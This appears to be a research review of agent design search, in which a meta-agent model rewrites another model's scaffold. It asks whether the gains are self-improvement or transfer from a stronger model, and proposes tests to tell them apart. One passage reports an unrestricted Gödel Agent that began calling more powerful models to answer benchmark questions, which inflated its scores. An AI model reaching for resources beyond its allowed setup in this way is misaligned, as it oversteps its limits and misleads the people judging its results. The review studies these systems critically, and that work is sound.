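# Do Agent Design Searches Improve Themselves, or Pass On a Stronger Model's Knowledge?

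## What is agent design search, and which model does what?

Agent design search is a method for improving an AI agent without retraining its language model. A language model called the meta-agent rewrites the prompts, code and tools around a model, often a different one. A program scores each version on a set of tasks, and the scores guide the next round of rewriting. The target agent is the model that solves the tasks, together with its current prompts, code and tools, and papers report its score. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) gave the field an early name and the term "meta agent". To save money, they had GPT-4 write agents that ran on GPT-3.5.

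### What a scaffold does

A language model on its own turns one piece of text into another and keeps nothing afterwards. To repair a program, it needs something around it to supply the files, run the commands it writes and return the results. This surrounding layer of prompts, code, tools, memory and control flow is called the scaffold, or the harness in many papers from 2026. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) counts a model as an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when it is called once without them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes an agent as a pair $(\theta, \Sigma)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and $\Sigma$ for the scaffold. Agent design search changes $\Sigma$ and keeps $\theta$ fixed.

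In a bare call on a short programming exercise, the model receives a description of a function, writes the code, and passes or fails. A few lines of ordinary software around that call can run the code against the tests and, if it fails, send the model the problem, its failed attempt and the error message, and ask for a corrected version. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, ran this loop on seven unchanged models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86.6% at the first attempt and 95.7% after one retry. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B went from 67.1% to 76.8% over four retries. Some benchmarks include such a loop in the score that people quote for a model. The main figure in Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, a page on a coding benchmark of 225 exercises, is the pass rate after the second attempt.

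This helps even though the model is no better than before, partly because a model that samples its answers will sometimes get right on the second try what it got wrong on the first. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) separated the effect of extra attempts from that of error messages, using 378 Python tasks and up to eight retries. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 56.6% of the tasks on its first attempt. With retries, it reached 68.8% when the prompt contained its failed program and the test output, and 74.9% when the prompt simply repeated the original question. At 7 billion parameters, the two kinds of retry did not differ significantly. So the feedback may add nothing, at least for small models on short problems. Retrying without feedback still depends on the scaffold, though, because tests are needed to identify a correct attempt.

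A scaffold can also store intermediate results between calls, which lets a model take part in computations that it could not finish in one call. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, show this for the problem of deciding whether a network of one-way links contains a path from point A to point B. Their model answers only whether a link runs directly from one point to another. The scaffold keeps lists of the points already visited and the points still to explore, and queries the model link by link until it reaches B or runs out of points. This procedure always gives the right answer. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory holds, a transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size cannot be right on every network when it answers by itself with at most a short chain of written reasoning. The proof concerns worst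 cases, and Gai and colleagues also found, on arithmetic problems, that a long enough chain of reasoning can make up for the lack of a scaffold.

They then tried to train the benefit of scaffolding into the model's weights. A scaffold that called the small open model Qwen3-1.7B 85 times reached 43.6% on competition mathematics. After training on transcripts of those runs, the same model levelled off near 36% when it answered in a single pass.

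The choice of scaffold can matter a great deal on longer tasks. Terminal-Bench 2 is a set of 89 tasks that an agent must carry out at a computer's command line. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in seven scaffolds. The model passes 13.9% of the tasks in OpenHands, 27.5% in Claude Code, and 37.6% in a scaffold that the paper's search produced. The 37.6% is somewhat inflated because the search ran on the same 89 tasks as the final scoring. Even among the hand-built scaffolds, though, the best score is two and a half times the worst.

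### One turn of the search

A search starts from a seed scaffold, and researchers measure its gain against that seed, so a simple seed leaves more room for improvement. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately uses a simple one, with a few sentences of instructions plus tools for handling files and running commands. Its run with the model MiniMax M2.5, on 64 of the Terminal-Bench 2 tasks, shows what happens in a single turn.

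The target agent first attempts a group of tasks. Each attempt leaves a record of its messages, commands, outputs and final pass or fail result. The meta-agent reads these records, called execution evidence, in raw or digested form before it edits anything.

The next step is to diagnose the failures. A list of failed tasks is little use by itself, because two runs can time out for different reasons. Zhang and colleagues' system therefore groups failures by what the checker rejected, how the agent's behaviour contributed, and which habit lay behind it. MiniMax often finished without writing the required file. It also passed content to tools in the wrong format and got stuck in long runs of tool calls.

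The meta-agent then proposes several small edits, each aimed at one such pattern. The seed instructed the agent to start by inspecting the workspace and finding the "smallest relevant edit surface". One edit replaced this with an instruction to work out which output file the task needs and create a first version as early as possible. Another turned on a limit of 50 tool messages, with a warning that the agent seems to be stuck and should take the smallest remaining step.

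The system scores each candidate scaffold by running the target agent again with it, both on the original tasks and on others whose records the meta-agent never sees. It keeps an edit if the agent passes more tasks in at least one group and no fewer in the other. It adds those edits to the scaffold for the next turn and logs the rejected ones. Over the whole run, MiniMax's pass rate rose from 42.2% to 53.9%, the equivalent of seven or eight more tasks out of 64. Because the unseen tasks helped decide which edits to keep, they are a weaker check than tasks the search never used.

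Other searches keep more than one scaffold at a time. Lee and colleagues store the code, scores and full records of every earlier scaffold in a folder, which the meta-agent searches with ordinary file-search commands. A typical run tries about 60 scaffolds over 20 turns. In the most demanding setting, the meta-agent opened a median of 82 files per turn.

They also tested how much the records matter, on a text classification problem. When the meta-agent saw only the code and scores of earlier candidates, its scaffolds had a median accuracy of 34.6%. Written summaries raised the median to only 34.9%, while the raw records raised it to 50.0%. The meta-agent was equally strong in all three conditions. A good edit therefore depends on both the meta-agent's skill and the evidence from the target agent's own runs, and a stronger meta-agent supplies only the skill.

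### Four jobs

The loop contains four separate jobs: solving the tasks, diagnosing the failures, editing the scaffold and selecting which edits to keep. Nothing requires one model to do them all. Lee and colleagues state the aim of the search as

$$H^* = \arg\max_H \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(\tau, x)\,],$$

where $x$ is a task, $\tau$ is the record of running a fixed model $M$ on it inside scaffold $H$, and $r$ is the score. The formula contains no term for the meta-agent. Two searches could report the same score for the same model although a far stronger model wrote the scaffold in one of them.

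| Job | Lee and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Solving | GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.6, depending on the experiment | MiniMax M2.5, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B or GLM-5 |
| Diagnosing | Claude Opus 4.6, working through Claude Code | An evaluation system groups the failures; the solving model chooses which to address |
| Editing | Claude Opus 4.6, working through Claude Code | The solving model |
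| Selecting | Scores on the search tasks | A fixed rule on pass counts |

In both cases selection is arithmetic, which is common where tasks have automatic checks. The interesting differences lie in diagnosis and editing, which the meta-agent does. Papers also call the meta-agent the evolver, builder, driver, proposer, optimizer or reflector. *Harness-R1* (2026) describes a meta-agent trained with reinforcement learning for editing alone. Its reward depends on how much its patches help a target agent whose weights never change. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) tests the meta-agent itself. The optimizer may write only the target agent's scaffold, and it is graded on how much the target agent improves.

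### Who improved whom?

Distillation ordinarily means training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one. The training changes the weaker model's weights, so it can then do some of what the stronger model does without further help. AI companies routinely make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models this way, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes.

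Agent design search can pass on a stronger model's knowledge as text, even though it changes no weights and so is not distillation in that sense. For example, Terminus-KIRA, one of Lee and colleagues' two seed scaffolds, scores 33.7% with Haiku on the public leaderboard. After Opus 4.6, a stronger model, rewrote the scaffolding, Haiku scored 37.6%.

Perhaps Haiku could already have solved the extra tasks, but the old scaffold prevented it. In that case, any careful reader of the logs, including Haiku, might have found the fix. Or perhaps Opus had knowledge of command-line work that Haiku lacked, and wrote it into a scaffold that Haiku now relies on in every run. The score of 37.6% is consistent with both explanations. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) uses the word "transfer" in its subtitle, "Strong-to-Weak Capability Transfer via Harnesses". Ren and colleagues count a change as self-improvement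 only if the agent's own activity brings it about. Telling the two explanations apart requires holding the target agent fixed and changing the meta-agent.

The distinction matters a good deal for forecasts of recursive self-improvement, though hardly at all to someone who just wants a cheap model to do better work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system autonomously designing and developing its own successor, and adds, "We are not there yet". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. Training a successor goes well beyond rewriting a scaffold, but scaffold rewriting is a form of the loop that researchers can already run and measure from end to end, and people cite its gains as early evidence.

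Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) conclude in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that a system which rewrites only its scaffold must eventually level off, even with no outside help, and that going further requires changing the weights or the architecture. They compare the model to a craftsman who can do more with better tools but whose hands become no more dexterous. The conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because it follows almost immediately from their assumption that each set of weights has a highest reachable quality. They propose an experiment to test whether new scaffolds widen what a fixed model can reach, but did not run it.

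If scaffold edits help only when a stronger model writes them, the process has a different limit, and possibly a much earlier one. Opus can then improve Haiku, and some stronger model can improve Opus, but no available model can do the same for the strongest one. The process would improve weaker models without advancing the frontier. One reason Zhang and colleagues give for having a model edit its own scaffold is that outside guidance may be "unavailable for frontier models". If models can write useful edits for themselves, the strongest model can run the loop too, at least until it reaches whatever ceiling its weights impose.

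## How did ADAS get its gains, and what did the search add?

Hu and colleagues reported some of the largest early gains from agent design search in a paper usually called ADAS, after its title's initials. They used only GPT-4 as the meta-agent, so we cannot tell from the headline scores how much of GPT-3.5's gain came from GPT-4's knowledge. The paper's appendices narrow this down somewhat, as does a 2025 rerun that tested whether the search learns as it runs.

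### How Meta Agent Search works

Hu and colleagues' algorithm, Meta Agent Search, represents every agent as a short Python program. The researchers supply a framework of under 100 lines that can query a language model and format its prompts. The meta-agent only has to write one function, `forward`, which takes a task and returns an answer. The function can call the target model any number of times with different instructions, run code, and repeat steps in a loop.

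One example in the paper is an agent that corrects its own answers. The program prompts GPT-3.5 to think step by step and solve the task, then prompts it again to criticise the answer. Unless GPT-3.5 judges the answer correct, the program sends it the answer and the criticism and prompts it for a better attempt, for up to five rounds. GPT-3.5 does all the reasoning, while the program determines what text goes into each call.

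The search keeps an archive of agents, each with its code and score. The archive starts with agents that researchers had designed by hand, five of them for one benchmark and seven for the other four. Each iteration then goes like this:

1. The meta-agent reads the archive and comes up with a new agent. It returns its reasoning, a name and the code of the `forward` function.
2. It reviews its own proposal, checking whether the idea really differs from what the archive already holds and whether the code does what it should. It can replace the idea altogether at this point.
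3. It goes over the code again, using a list of common mistakes that the researchers had compiled.
4. The new agent, with GPT-3.5 inside it, attempts a set of validation questions. If the code crashes, the meta-agent sees the error message and tries to repair it, up to five times.
5. The agent enters the archive with its score, whether or not it beat the others.

The prompt relies heavily on the meta-agent's existing knowledge. It describes the meta-agent as "deeply familiar with prompting techniques and the agent works from the literature" and encourages it to borrow ideas from academic papers. The meta-agent gets much less information about GPT-3.5. It receives each earlier agent's score, but not the questions that agent got wrong or its responses. Hu and colleagues suggest detailed logs as a future improvement.

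The model that the paper calls "GPT-4" throughout was an early version of GPT-4o from May 2024. The search ran for 25 iterations on one benchmark and 30 on the others. One search costs roughly $300 to $500, mostly for GPT-3.5 calls, because every candidate has to answer all the validation questions. Saving money is a good reason to use a cheap target agent, but a weak reason to leave out a control run with GPT-3.5 in both roles, since that run should have cost about the same as the original.

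### What the search achieved

The experiments used five benchmarks. MGSM consists of grade-school maths problems in several languages. DROP consists of questions about a passage of text, and answering them often requires counting or arithmetic. MMLU covers many school and university subjects, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. In ARC, the solver works out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another.

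The table gives GPT-3.5's scores on test questions that the search did not use for scoring. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except on DROP, where the F1 score gives partial credit for overlap with the right answer. Chain-of-thought, the simplest hand-designed agent, only prompts the model to reason step by step.

| Benchmark | Chain-of-thought | Best hand-designed agent | Meta Agent Search | Meta Agent Search, starting from an empty archive |
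|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 28.0 | 39.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| DROP | 64.2 | 65.8 | 79.4 | 73.9 |
| MMLU | 65.4 | 65.9 | 69.6 | 68.5 |
| GPQA | 29.2 | 31.6 | 34.6 | 32.7 |
| ARC | 6.0 | 8.0 | 13.7 | not reported |

GPT-3.5 was already an old model in 2024, so these numbers are now of historical interest. The gains on MGSM and DROP are far larger than their margins of error, which are about 3.5 points and 1 point respectively. The gains on MMLU and GPQA are only about as large as their margins. The ARC result comes from 60 test questions, and ADAS picked its top ARC agents by their scores on those same questions, so 13.7 is probably a little too high.

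The margins of error account only for the sampling of test questions, and a second search could turn out quite differently. On MGSM, the search did 14 points better when it started from nothing than when it started from seven good designs. Hu and colleagues suspect that starting without examples led to more varied ideas. They may be right, but with only one run of each, the difference could also be luck.

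The baseline score in the table may also be low. *GPT-3.5 Turbo*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists the model at 56.3 on MGSM, twice the table's chain-of-thought score and slightly more than the search reached from its usual starting archive. The page is a secondary source and test conditions vary, so I would not give it too much weight.

 

If the figure is roughly right, however, part of the MGSM gain came from fixing a problem that had lowered the starting agents' scores. One possible cause is the framework's requirement that GPT-3.5 return every answer in a strict data format. The DROP gain seems less likely to have come from such a fix, because the same page lists a DROP score of 70.2, well below the 79.4 that the search achieved.

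### Knowledge, method or extra attempts?

GPT-4o had knowledge to pass on. *Commands to install repo*, a copy of the notes for OpenAI's testing code, lists it at 90.5 on MGSM, 83.4 on DROP, 88.7 on MMLU and 53.6 on GPQA. Hu and colleagues report GPT-4o's own scores only for ARC, where it reached 17.7 with chain-of-thought, higher than GPT-3.5 scored even in its best scaffold.

If the scaffolds had passed on GPT-4o's knowledge of school subjects and science, we would expect to see it on MMLU and GPQA, where GPT-4o was more than 20 points ahead of GPT-3.5. But GPT-3.5 gained least on those two benchmarks. This makes sense because one short program can't contain the facts needed to answer hundreds of unseen questions. Hu and colleagues similarly think that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge for many of the science questions, whereas its mistakes in maths and reading were often slips that a better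 procedure could catch.

So whatever GPT-4o passed on was probably method. The agents it wrote for MGSM also worked on some other tests, which supports this. On GSM8K, another set of school maths problems, the best of them scored 69.5, against 43.6 for the best hand-designed agent. They even did better on DROP, with 71.9 against 65.8, but not on GPQA.

GPT-3.5 might still have been unable to come up with these methods. *GPT-3.5 Turbo* gives September 2021 as the end of the model's training data, before any of the seven hand-designed agents was published. Any meta-agent can copy from those agents when they are in the archive, but it has to supply the ideas itself when the archive starts empty. GPT-4o still beat every hand-designed agent on all four benchmarks tested with an empty archive, but a model that had never read about such techniques could have struggled.

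Extra computation is another possible source of the gain. The best ARC agent asks GPT-3.5 for five programs and discards those that solve none of the example grids. For each remaining program, it collects general feedback and comments from three simulated experts on efficiency, readability and simplicity. It then revises each program three times and chooses among the best three. By a count of the calls in the published code, this takes up to 41 per puzzle, compared with one for chain-of-thought.

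GPT-3.5 probably got little out of the panel of experts' advice, though the panel looks like design knowledge that a stronger model might contribute. A line in the published code, meant to remove redundancy, splits all the feedback into single words, drops the repeats and joins the rest in arbitrary order, so GPT-3.5 received a jumble of words. Most of the gain may have come from writing several programs and keeping those that solve the most examples. That would fit Verma's finding that small models can gain at least as much from fresh attempts as from feedback.

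Hu and colleagues moved their three best ARC agents to other models, and the results are the most informative evidence on distillation. The last column below shows the best of the three for each model.

| Model solving the puzzles | Chain-of-thought | Best hand-designed agent | Best agent from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 13.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.3 | 6.3 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4o | 17.7 | 23.0 | 37.0 |
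| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25.3 | 39.3 | 48.3 |

GPT-4o gained 14 points from a scaffold that GPT-4o had written. Nothing in that scaffold can have come from a stronger model, so a model can evidently write a helpful procedure that it does not follow unprompted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was better than GPT-4o at these puzzles, also gained. However, this was not a same-model run, because GPT-3.5's scores guided the search. The result also does not show whether GPT-3.5 could have written anything as useful for itself.

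### Would better prompts have been enough?

Hu and colleagues also compared their search with OPRO, a method in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on earlier prompts' scores. OPRO changes only the prompt's wording, so the comparison could in principle show what a strong helper achieves without searching over code. OPRO scored 30.6 on MGSM, less than three points above chain-of-thought and well below the best hand-designed agent. It did better on DROP, at 69.1.

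The paper does not say which model wrote those prompts. If it was GPT-4o, then a strong helper that could only change the wording achieved little on MGSM, and most of the gain there depended on being able to write programs. If it was GPT-3.5, the comparison changes both the helper and the search method, so their effects can't be separated. Even in the first case, some of the gain might come from extra calls to GPT-3.5, because a program, unlike a reworded prompt, can make dozens of them per question.

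### A rerun that ignored earlier agents

Meta Agent Search is meant to build on its own discoveries. Hu and colleagues describe how the best ARC agent combined ideas from iterations 5, 11 and 12. But an account like this is easy to construct afterwards, and it does not show that the search would have done worse without its memory.

El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, tested this directly. They kept GPT-4o as the meta-agent and GPT-3.5 as the target agent, and ran 30 iterations on each of the four benchmarks other than ARC. They changed only which earlier agents the meta-agent could see. In their notation, the meta-agent draws a new agent

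$$f_t \sim \Pi(\,\cdot \mid \phi(A)\,),$$

where $A$ is the archive, $\phi$ selects the part of it that goes into the prompt, and $\Pi$ is the distribution of designs that GPT-4o produces in response. In the original method, $\phi$ selects everything. In a second version, it always selects the seven hand-designed agents and their scores, so the meta-agent never sees anything it has made. A third version shows it the seven best agents found so far.

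El and colleagues ran each version three times, chose the agent with the best score on the training questions, and tested it on separate ones. The table shows the averages.

| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | Meta-agent sees all earlier agents | Meta-agent sees only the hand-designed agents | Meta-agent sees the seven best so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| DROP | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
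| MMLU | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

When the search did not use its own earlier designs, the average gain over the hand-designed agents rose from 3.2 points to 6.9. Nearly three quarters of that difference comes from MGSM, where scores varied by several points between runs. With three runs per version, it is safer to conclude that the full archive did not help than that it lowered scores. The original method also gained only 2.8 points on MGSM in this rerun, compared with 14.4 in Hu and colleagues' paper.

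El and colleagues recommend showing the meta-agent the best agents so far. This seems to work better than showing it every agent so far, but it did no better on the test questions than showing it only the hand-designed agents.

When the meta-agent sees only the hand-designed agents, it has the same information for its thirtieth proposal as for its first. GPT-4o could have written all thirty before GPT-3.5 tried any of them, and apart from repairs to crashing code, the outcome would have been the same. The designs come from what GPT-4o already knew and the seven examples in the prompt, and GPT-3.5's scores are used only to pick the winner. This process is closer to drawing 30 samples from a stronger model's prior knowledge than to an agent learning from its own mistakes.

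It still doesn't show that only a stronger model could have supplied the designs. GPT-3.5 has prior knowledge too, and El and colleagues did not draw 30 designs from it. Another of their measurements suggests that GPT-3.5 already had much of the necessary ability. In the version of the search that ignored earlier work, the best single agent averaged only about 56% on the MGSM training questions, but 95.3% of the questions were solved by at least one of the 90 agents from the three runs. The questions are not multiple-choice, so lucky guesses cannot explain much of that. GPT-3.5 could evidently reach most of the answers with some set of instructions, and the hard part was getting it to do so reliably.

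The designed agents also cost more to run per question than the hand-designed ones, which again raises the possibility that extra calls account for some of the gain. El and colleagues calculated the cost per correct answer and found that the designed agents became cheaper only on DROP and MMLU, and only after about 15,000 questions.

The results above are for a meta-agent that sees code and scores. In the text classification experiment by Lee and colleagues, the best of Opus's independent proposals scored 44.2% on the search tasks. A search that showed Opus only code and scores reached 41.3% at best, so there too, memory of earlier scores added nothing. A search that showed Opus the full records reached 56.7%, so a search can add a good deal to the meta-agent's prior knowledge when the meta-agent has that evidence.

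### Other searches with a similar division of labour

A strong meta-agent does not guarantee a gain. *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) reran Meta Agent Search with Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing the agents and GPT-4o-mini solving the tasks. The resulting agents averaged 67.2 over six benchmarks of maths, coding and reading, while GPT-4o-mini without any scaffold averaged 72.8. The agents scored higher than unscaffolded GPT-4o-mini on DROP, but 13 points lower on hard maths problems and 18 points lower on a set of short programming tasks.

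AFlow, the paper's own method, averaged 80.3 with the same two models. It gives the meta-agent logs of predictions beside the expected answers, scores each candidate five times, and records whether each change helped. It also supplies human-designed building blocks, such as a step that combines several answers. Researchers have an incentive to get the most out of their own method when comparing it with a rival, but a 13-point gap with both models held fixed is hard to attribute to the meta-agent's knowledge.

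The target agent's own results also shaped the scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote one scaffold for HumanEval in a search with GPT-4o-mini as the target agent, and another in a search with DeepSeek-V2.5. GPT-4o-mini scored 94.7 with the first and 90.8 with the second. Sonnet's score rose from 90.8 without a scaffold to 95.4 with the one it had written for GPT-4o-mini, much as GPT-4o had gained from its own work on ARC.

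*Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lets an agent rewrite its own code, including the code that does the rewriting. With GPT-3.5 answering the test questions, the agent scored 64.2 on MGSM and 80.9 on DROP. The paper presents the MGSM score as a clear improvement on Meta Agent Search. It is higher than the 53.4 reported for that method, but lower than the 67.5 that Hu and colleagues had reached by running the search from an empty archive.

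A version without restrictions scored far higher, with 90.6 on MGSM, 87.9 on MMLU and 55.7 on GPQA. Yin and colleagues found that the agent had begun to call more powerful models such as GPT-4o for help. All three scores are within about two points of those OpenAI lists for GPT-4o alone. In this case the stronger model was simply answering questions, so the scores are almost no evidence of improvement in GPT-3.5.

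Lee and colleagues come closest to a same-model comparison. On Terminal-Bench 2, Opus 4.6 wrote a scaffold for itself and scored 76.4% with it, compared with 74.7% with the better of the two hand-built scaffolds the search started from. That is a difference of one or two tasks out of 89. Lee and colleagues leave comparing different meta-agents to future work, just as Hu and colleagues do with improving the meta-agent.

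| Search | Model that writes the scaffold | Model that solves the tasks | Same model in both roles? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-V2.5 during the main searches | Only in a small trial on writing a novel, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Gödel Agent (Yin and colleagues) | Not named in the main text | GPT-3.5; the unrestricted version also called GPT-4o | Not stated in the main text |
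| Meta-Harness (Lee and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 | Only on Terminal-Bench 2, with Claude Opus 4.6 |

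## What would make a gain self-improvement rather than distillation?

Researchers have classified ADAS in conflicting ways. Ren and colleagues list it among the methods by which agents improve their own scaffolds. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) states that it is not self-improving. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) would count a search like ADAS as distillation if a teacher's experience shaped the program that the weaker model runs.

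The definitions behind these verdicts overlap. Ren and colleagues say an agent improves itself when its own activity produces a signal, such as a critique or a proposed edit, that leads to a lasting change in its weights or scaffold. Luo and colleagues count a process as distillation if an identifiable teacher supplies evidence, the process derives reusable knowledge from it, and the student keeps that knowledge after the teacher is gone. They allow the teacher and the student to be the same agent, so an agent that keeps notes on its own failures and reads them next time satisfies both definitions.

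Three narrower tests are more useful than the labels "self-improvement" and "distillation", because a search can pass one test and fail another. The origin test is whether the useful content of an edit came from the target agent's runs rather than from what the meta-agent already knew. The substitution test is whether the target agent's own model could have written the edit. The recursion test is whether the improved agent is better at making further improvements.

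### Origin

El and colleagues ran a version of ADAS in which they showed GPT-4o only hand-designed agents. It fails the origin test almost completely, because nothing from GPT-3.5's runs reached the designs. An edit that records the exact input format an obscure tool requires would clearly pass, because a meta-agent could hardly produce it without the logs.

Most edits fall in between. Luo and colleagues illustrate distillation with a coding agent that has to adapt a project to a new version of a library. The agent replaces an outdated function everywhere and passes a narrow test, but the full test suite fails because the change broke something else, so the agent undoes it and makes a smaller repair. The lesson for other agents is to reproduce the failure first, keep edits local, run the full suite and roll back if anything else breaks. That lesson comes from a run, but any model trained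 on much programming advice already contains it. The only new information from the run may be that the advice mattered here.

To settle such a case, researchers need either a record that ties the edit to a log or an experiment that removes one ingredient, because reading the finished scaffold isn't enough. Lee and colleagues ran such an experiment on text classification. Median accuracy was about 15 points lower when the same meta-agent had no access to the raw records, which is a reasonable estimate of how much those records contributed on that problem.

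It also matters whose runs supply the evidence. In ordinary distillation, the teacher solves the tasks and the student learns from its solutions. A meta-agent may instead read the weaker model's failures and edit the scaffold without ever attempting the tasks itself. If those failures already contained everything useful, then on a strict reading of Luo and colleagues' first condition, the weaker model is its own teacher, even though a stronger model wrote the edit.

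### Substitution

The simplest way to pass the substitution test is to give one model every job. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this with ACE, a system that builds a playbook of short written tips for an agent. A Generator attempts a task, a Reflector draws lessons from the attempt, and a Curator turns the lessons into playbook entries, which ordinary code merges with the existing ones. ACE is closely related to agent design search but isn't an example of it, because it adds entries as it goes instead of scoring rival scaffolds.

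The main experiments used DeepSeek-V3.1 for all three roles. The stated reason was fairness, by "preventing knowledge transfer from a stronger Reflector or Curator to a weaker Generator". With the playbook, DeepSeek's average score on AppWorld, a set of tasks in apps such as email, rose from 42.4% to 59.4%, a 17-point gain that did not come from a stronger model.

Some models gain more than others from their own lessons. On FiNER, which involves labelling items in financial reports, ACE added 7.6 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 7.5 for GPT-5.1, but only 2.4 for Llama 3.3 70B. Zhang, Hu and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to weaker models giving noisier feedback.

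When the meta-agent is a different model, researchers have to find out whether the target's own model could have written the edit, or one just as helpful. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.67 on a data-processing task because it left out a filter for one type of event. It scored 1.0 with instructions it had written itself as meta-agent, and also when Qwen3.5-9B, a far smaller model, prescribed the same steps. The missing step therefore didn't require a stronger model's knowledge, though this is a single task chosen as an illustration.

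A failed substitution is harder to interpret than a successful one, because a model that writes a poor edit once might write a good one in thirty tries, and the search would then select it by its score. Still, some models may be unable to do the job. Robeyns and colleagues found that much smaller models could run their agent and solve many of the benchmark tasks, but that improving the agent's code was long and complicated work that required powerful models.

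So a weak model's logs could contain all the information needed for an edit that the model itself can't write. Such a search would pass the origin test but fail the substitution test. The opposite has already happened with GPT-4o, which wrote a scaffold without reading any logs and did better on ARC with it.

### Recursion

*Learning from Revision Consequences* (2026) describes a shift in research from improving what an agent does to improving how it improves, in the hope that gains will compound. Robeyns and colleagues built a coding agent called SICA that edits its own code, with the best version so far always making the next edit. Editing an agent is a programming job, so a better tool for changing files should help with later edits as well as with the benchmark. For most other tasks, getting better at the task helps much less with later edits. For example, a scaffold that helps GPT-3.5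 solve coloured-grid puzzles is unlikely to help it write scaffolds.

A rising score isn't enough to show recursion, because each round also starts from a better agent than the one before. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) controls for this. An outer loop rewrites the instructions that tell a model how to improve a scaffold, and the system tries each new set in two fresh improvement runs from the same original scaffold. If the new instructions lead to better scaffolds, a better starting point can't be the reason. An automatic check also rejects instructions that contain numbers or task names, which makes it harder to pass answers through them. One model, DeepSeek-flash, does all the work. However, the outer loop sees the results of the improvement runs, so they are not a held-out test.

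*Learning Meta-Skills for Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports a gain in the ability to build scaffolds. Gemini models built scaffolds for themselves in three settings, with or without scaffold-building skills learned from earlier attempts. The skills added 18.71 points on average. They also beat skills given directly to the model solving the tasks, by 14.14 points. In these settings, a model gained more from learning to build its own scaffolds than from learning about the tasks. This is one step of recursion, and a second step might add much less.

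*Hyperagents* (2026) describes agents that, without being asked, wrote code to track their own performance and support later improvements. Such code may be a sign of self-improvement, but an agent could have these tools and still not improve any faster.

The recursion test also doesn't depend on who wrote the edits. A stronger model could give a weaker one better instructions for improving itself, and the weaker model might then pass the recursion test but fail the substitution test.

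| Case | Origin | Substitution | Recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| El and colleagues: GPT-4o designs agents for GPT-3.5 from hand-made examples | Fails, since the designs come from prior knowledge and the prompt | Unknown, since GPT-3.5 did not try | Fails, since the meta-agent never changes |
| Hu and colleagues: GPT-4o uses its own ARC scaffold | Mostly fails, since GPT-4o saw scores but no logs | Passes | Fails |
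| Zhang, Hu and colleagues: ACE with DeepSeek-V3.1 in every role | Largely passes, though some runs also use answer labels | Passes by design | Not tested, since the scores are for solving tasks |
| Robeyns and colleagues: SICA edits its own code | Partly passes, since it can study earlier results | Depends on which models count as part of the agent | Built for it, but a rising score is not proof |
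| *Learning Meta-Skills for Agent Harness Design in Test-Time AI4AI*: Gemini learns to build its own scaffolds | Passes to the extent that the skills come from its own attempts | Passes | Passes for one step |

SICA is hard to classify on substitution because it contains two models. It runs mostly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the main agent can hand a problem to a helper that runs on o3-mini, a model trained for reasoning. It often did so on a set of maths and science questions. By itself, o3-mini scored 87% on the maths and 79% on the science, while the whole system averaged 76%. If an improvement to Sonnet's prompts comes from o3-mini, it could count as self-improvement by the pair or as help for Sonnet from a better reasoner.

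### Splitting the gain

Of the three tests, substitution is the easiest to turn into a number. Lin and colleagues point out that the final score of a search hides where the gain came from. The meta-agent may have written better edits, or the target agent may have made better use of them. They define the gain for a target model $f$ and a meta-agent $e$ as

$$\Delta(f,e) = J(f, H^{(f,e)}) - J(f, H_0),$$

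where $J$ is the score, $H_0$ is the seed scaffold and $H^{(f,e)}$ is the scaffold at the end of the search. If the model writes its own edits, the gain is $\Delta(f,f)$, the same-model gain. The gain with a stronger meta-agent $s$ then splits into two parts:

$$\Delta(f,s) = \Delta(f,f) + \big[\Delta(f,s) - \Delta(f,f)\big].$$

The part in brackets is the stronger-model premium.

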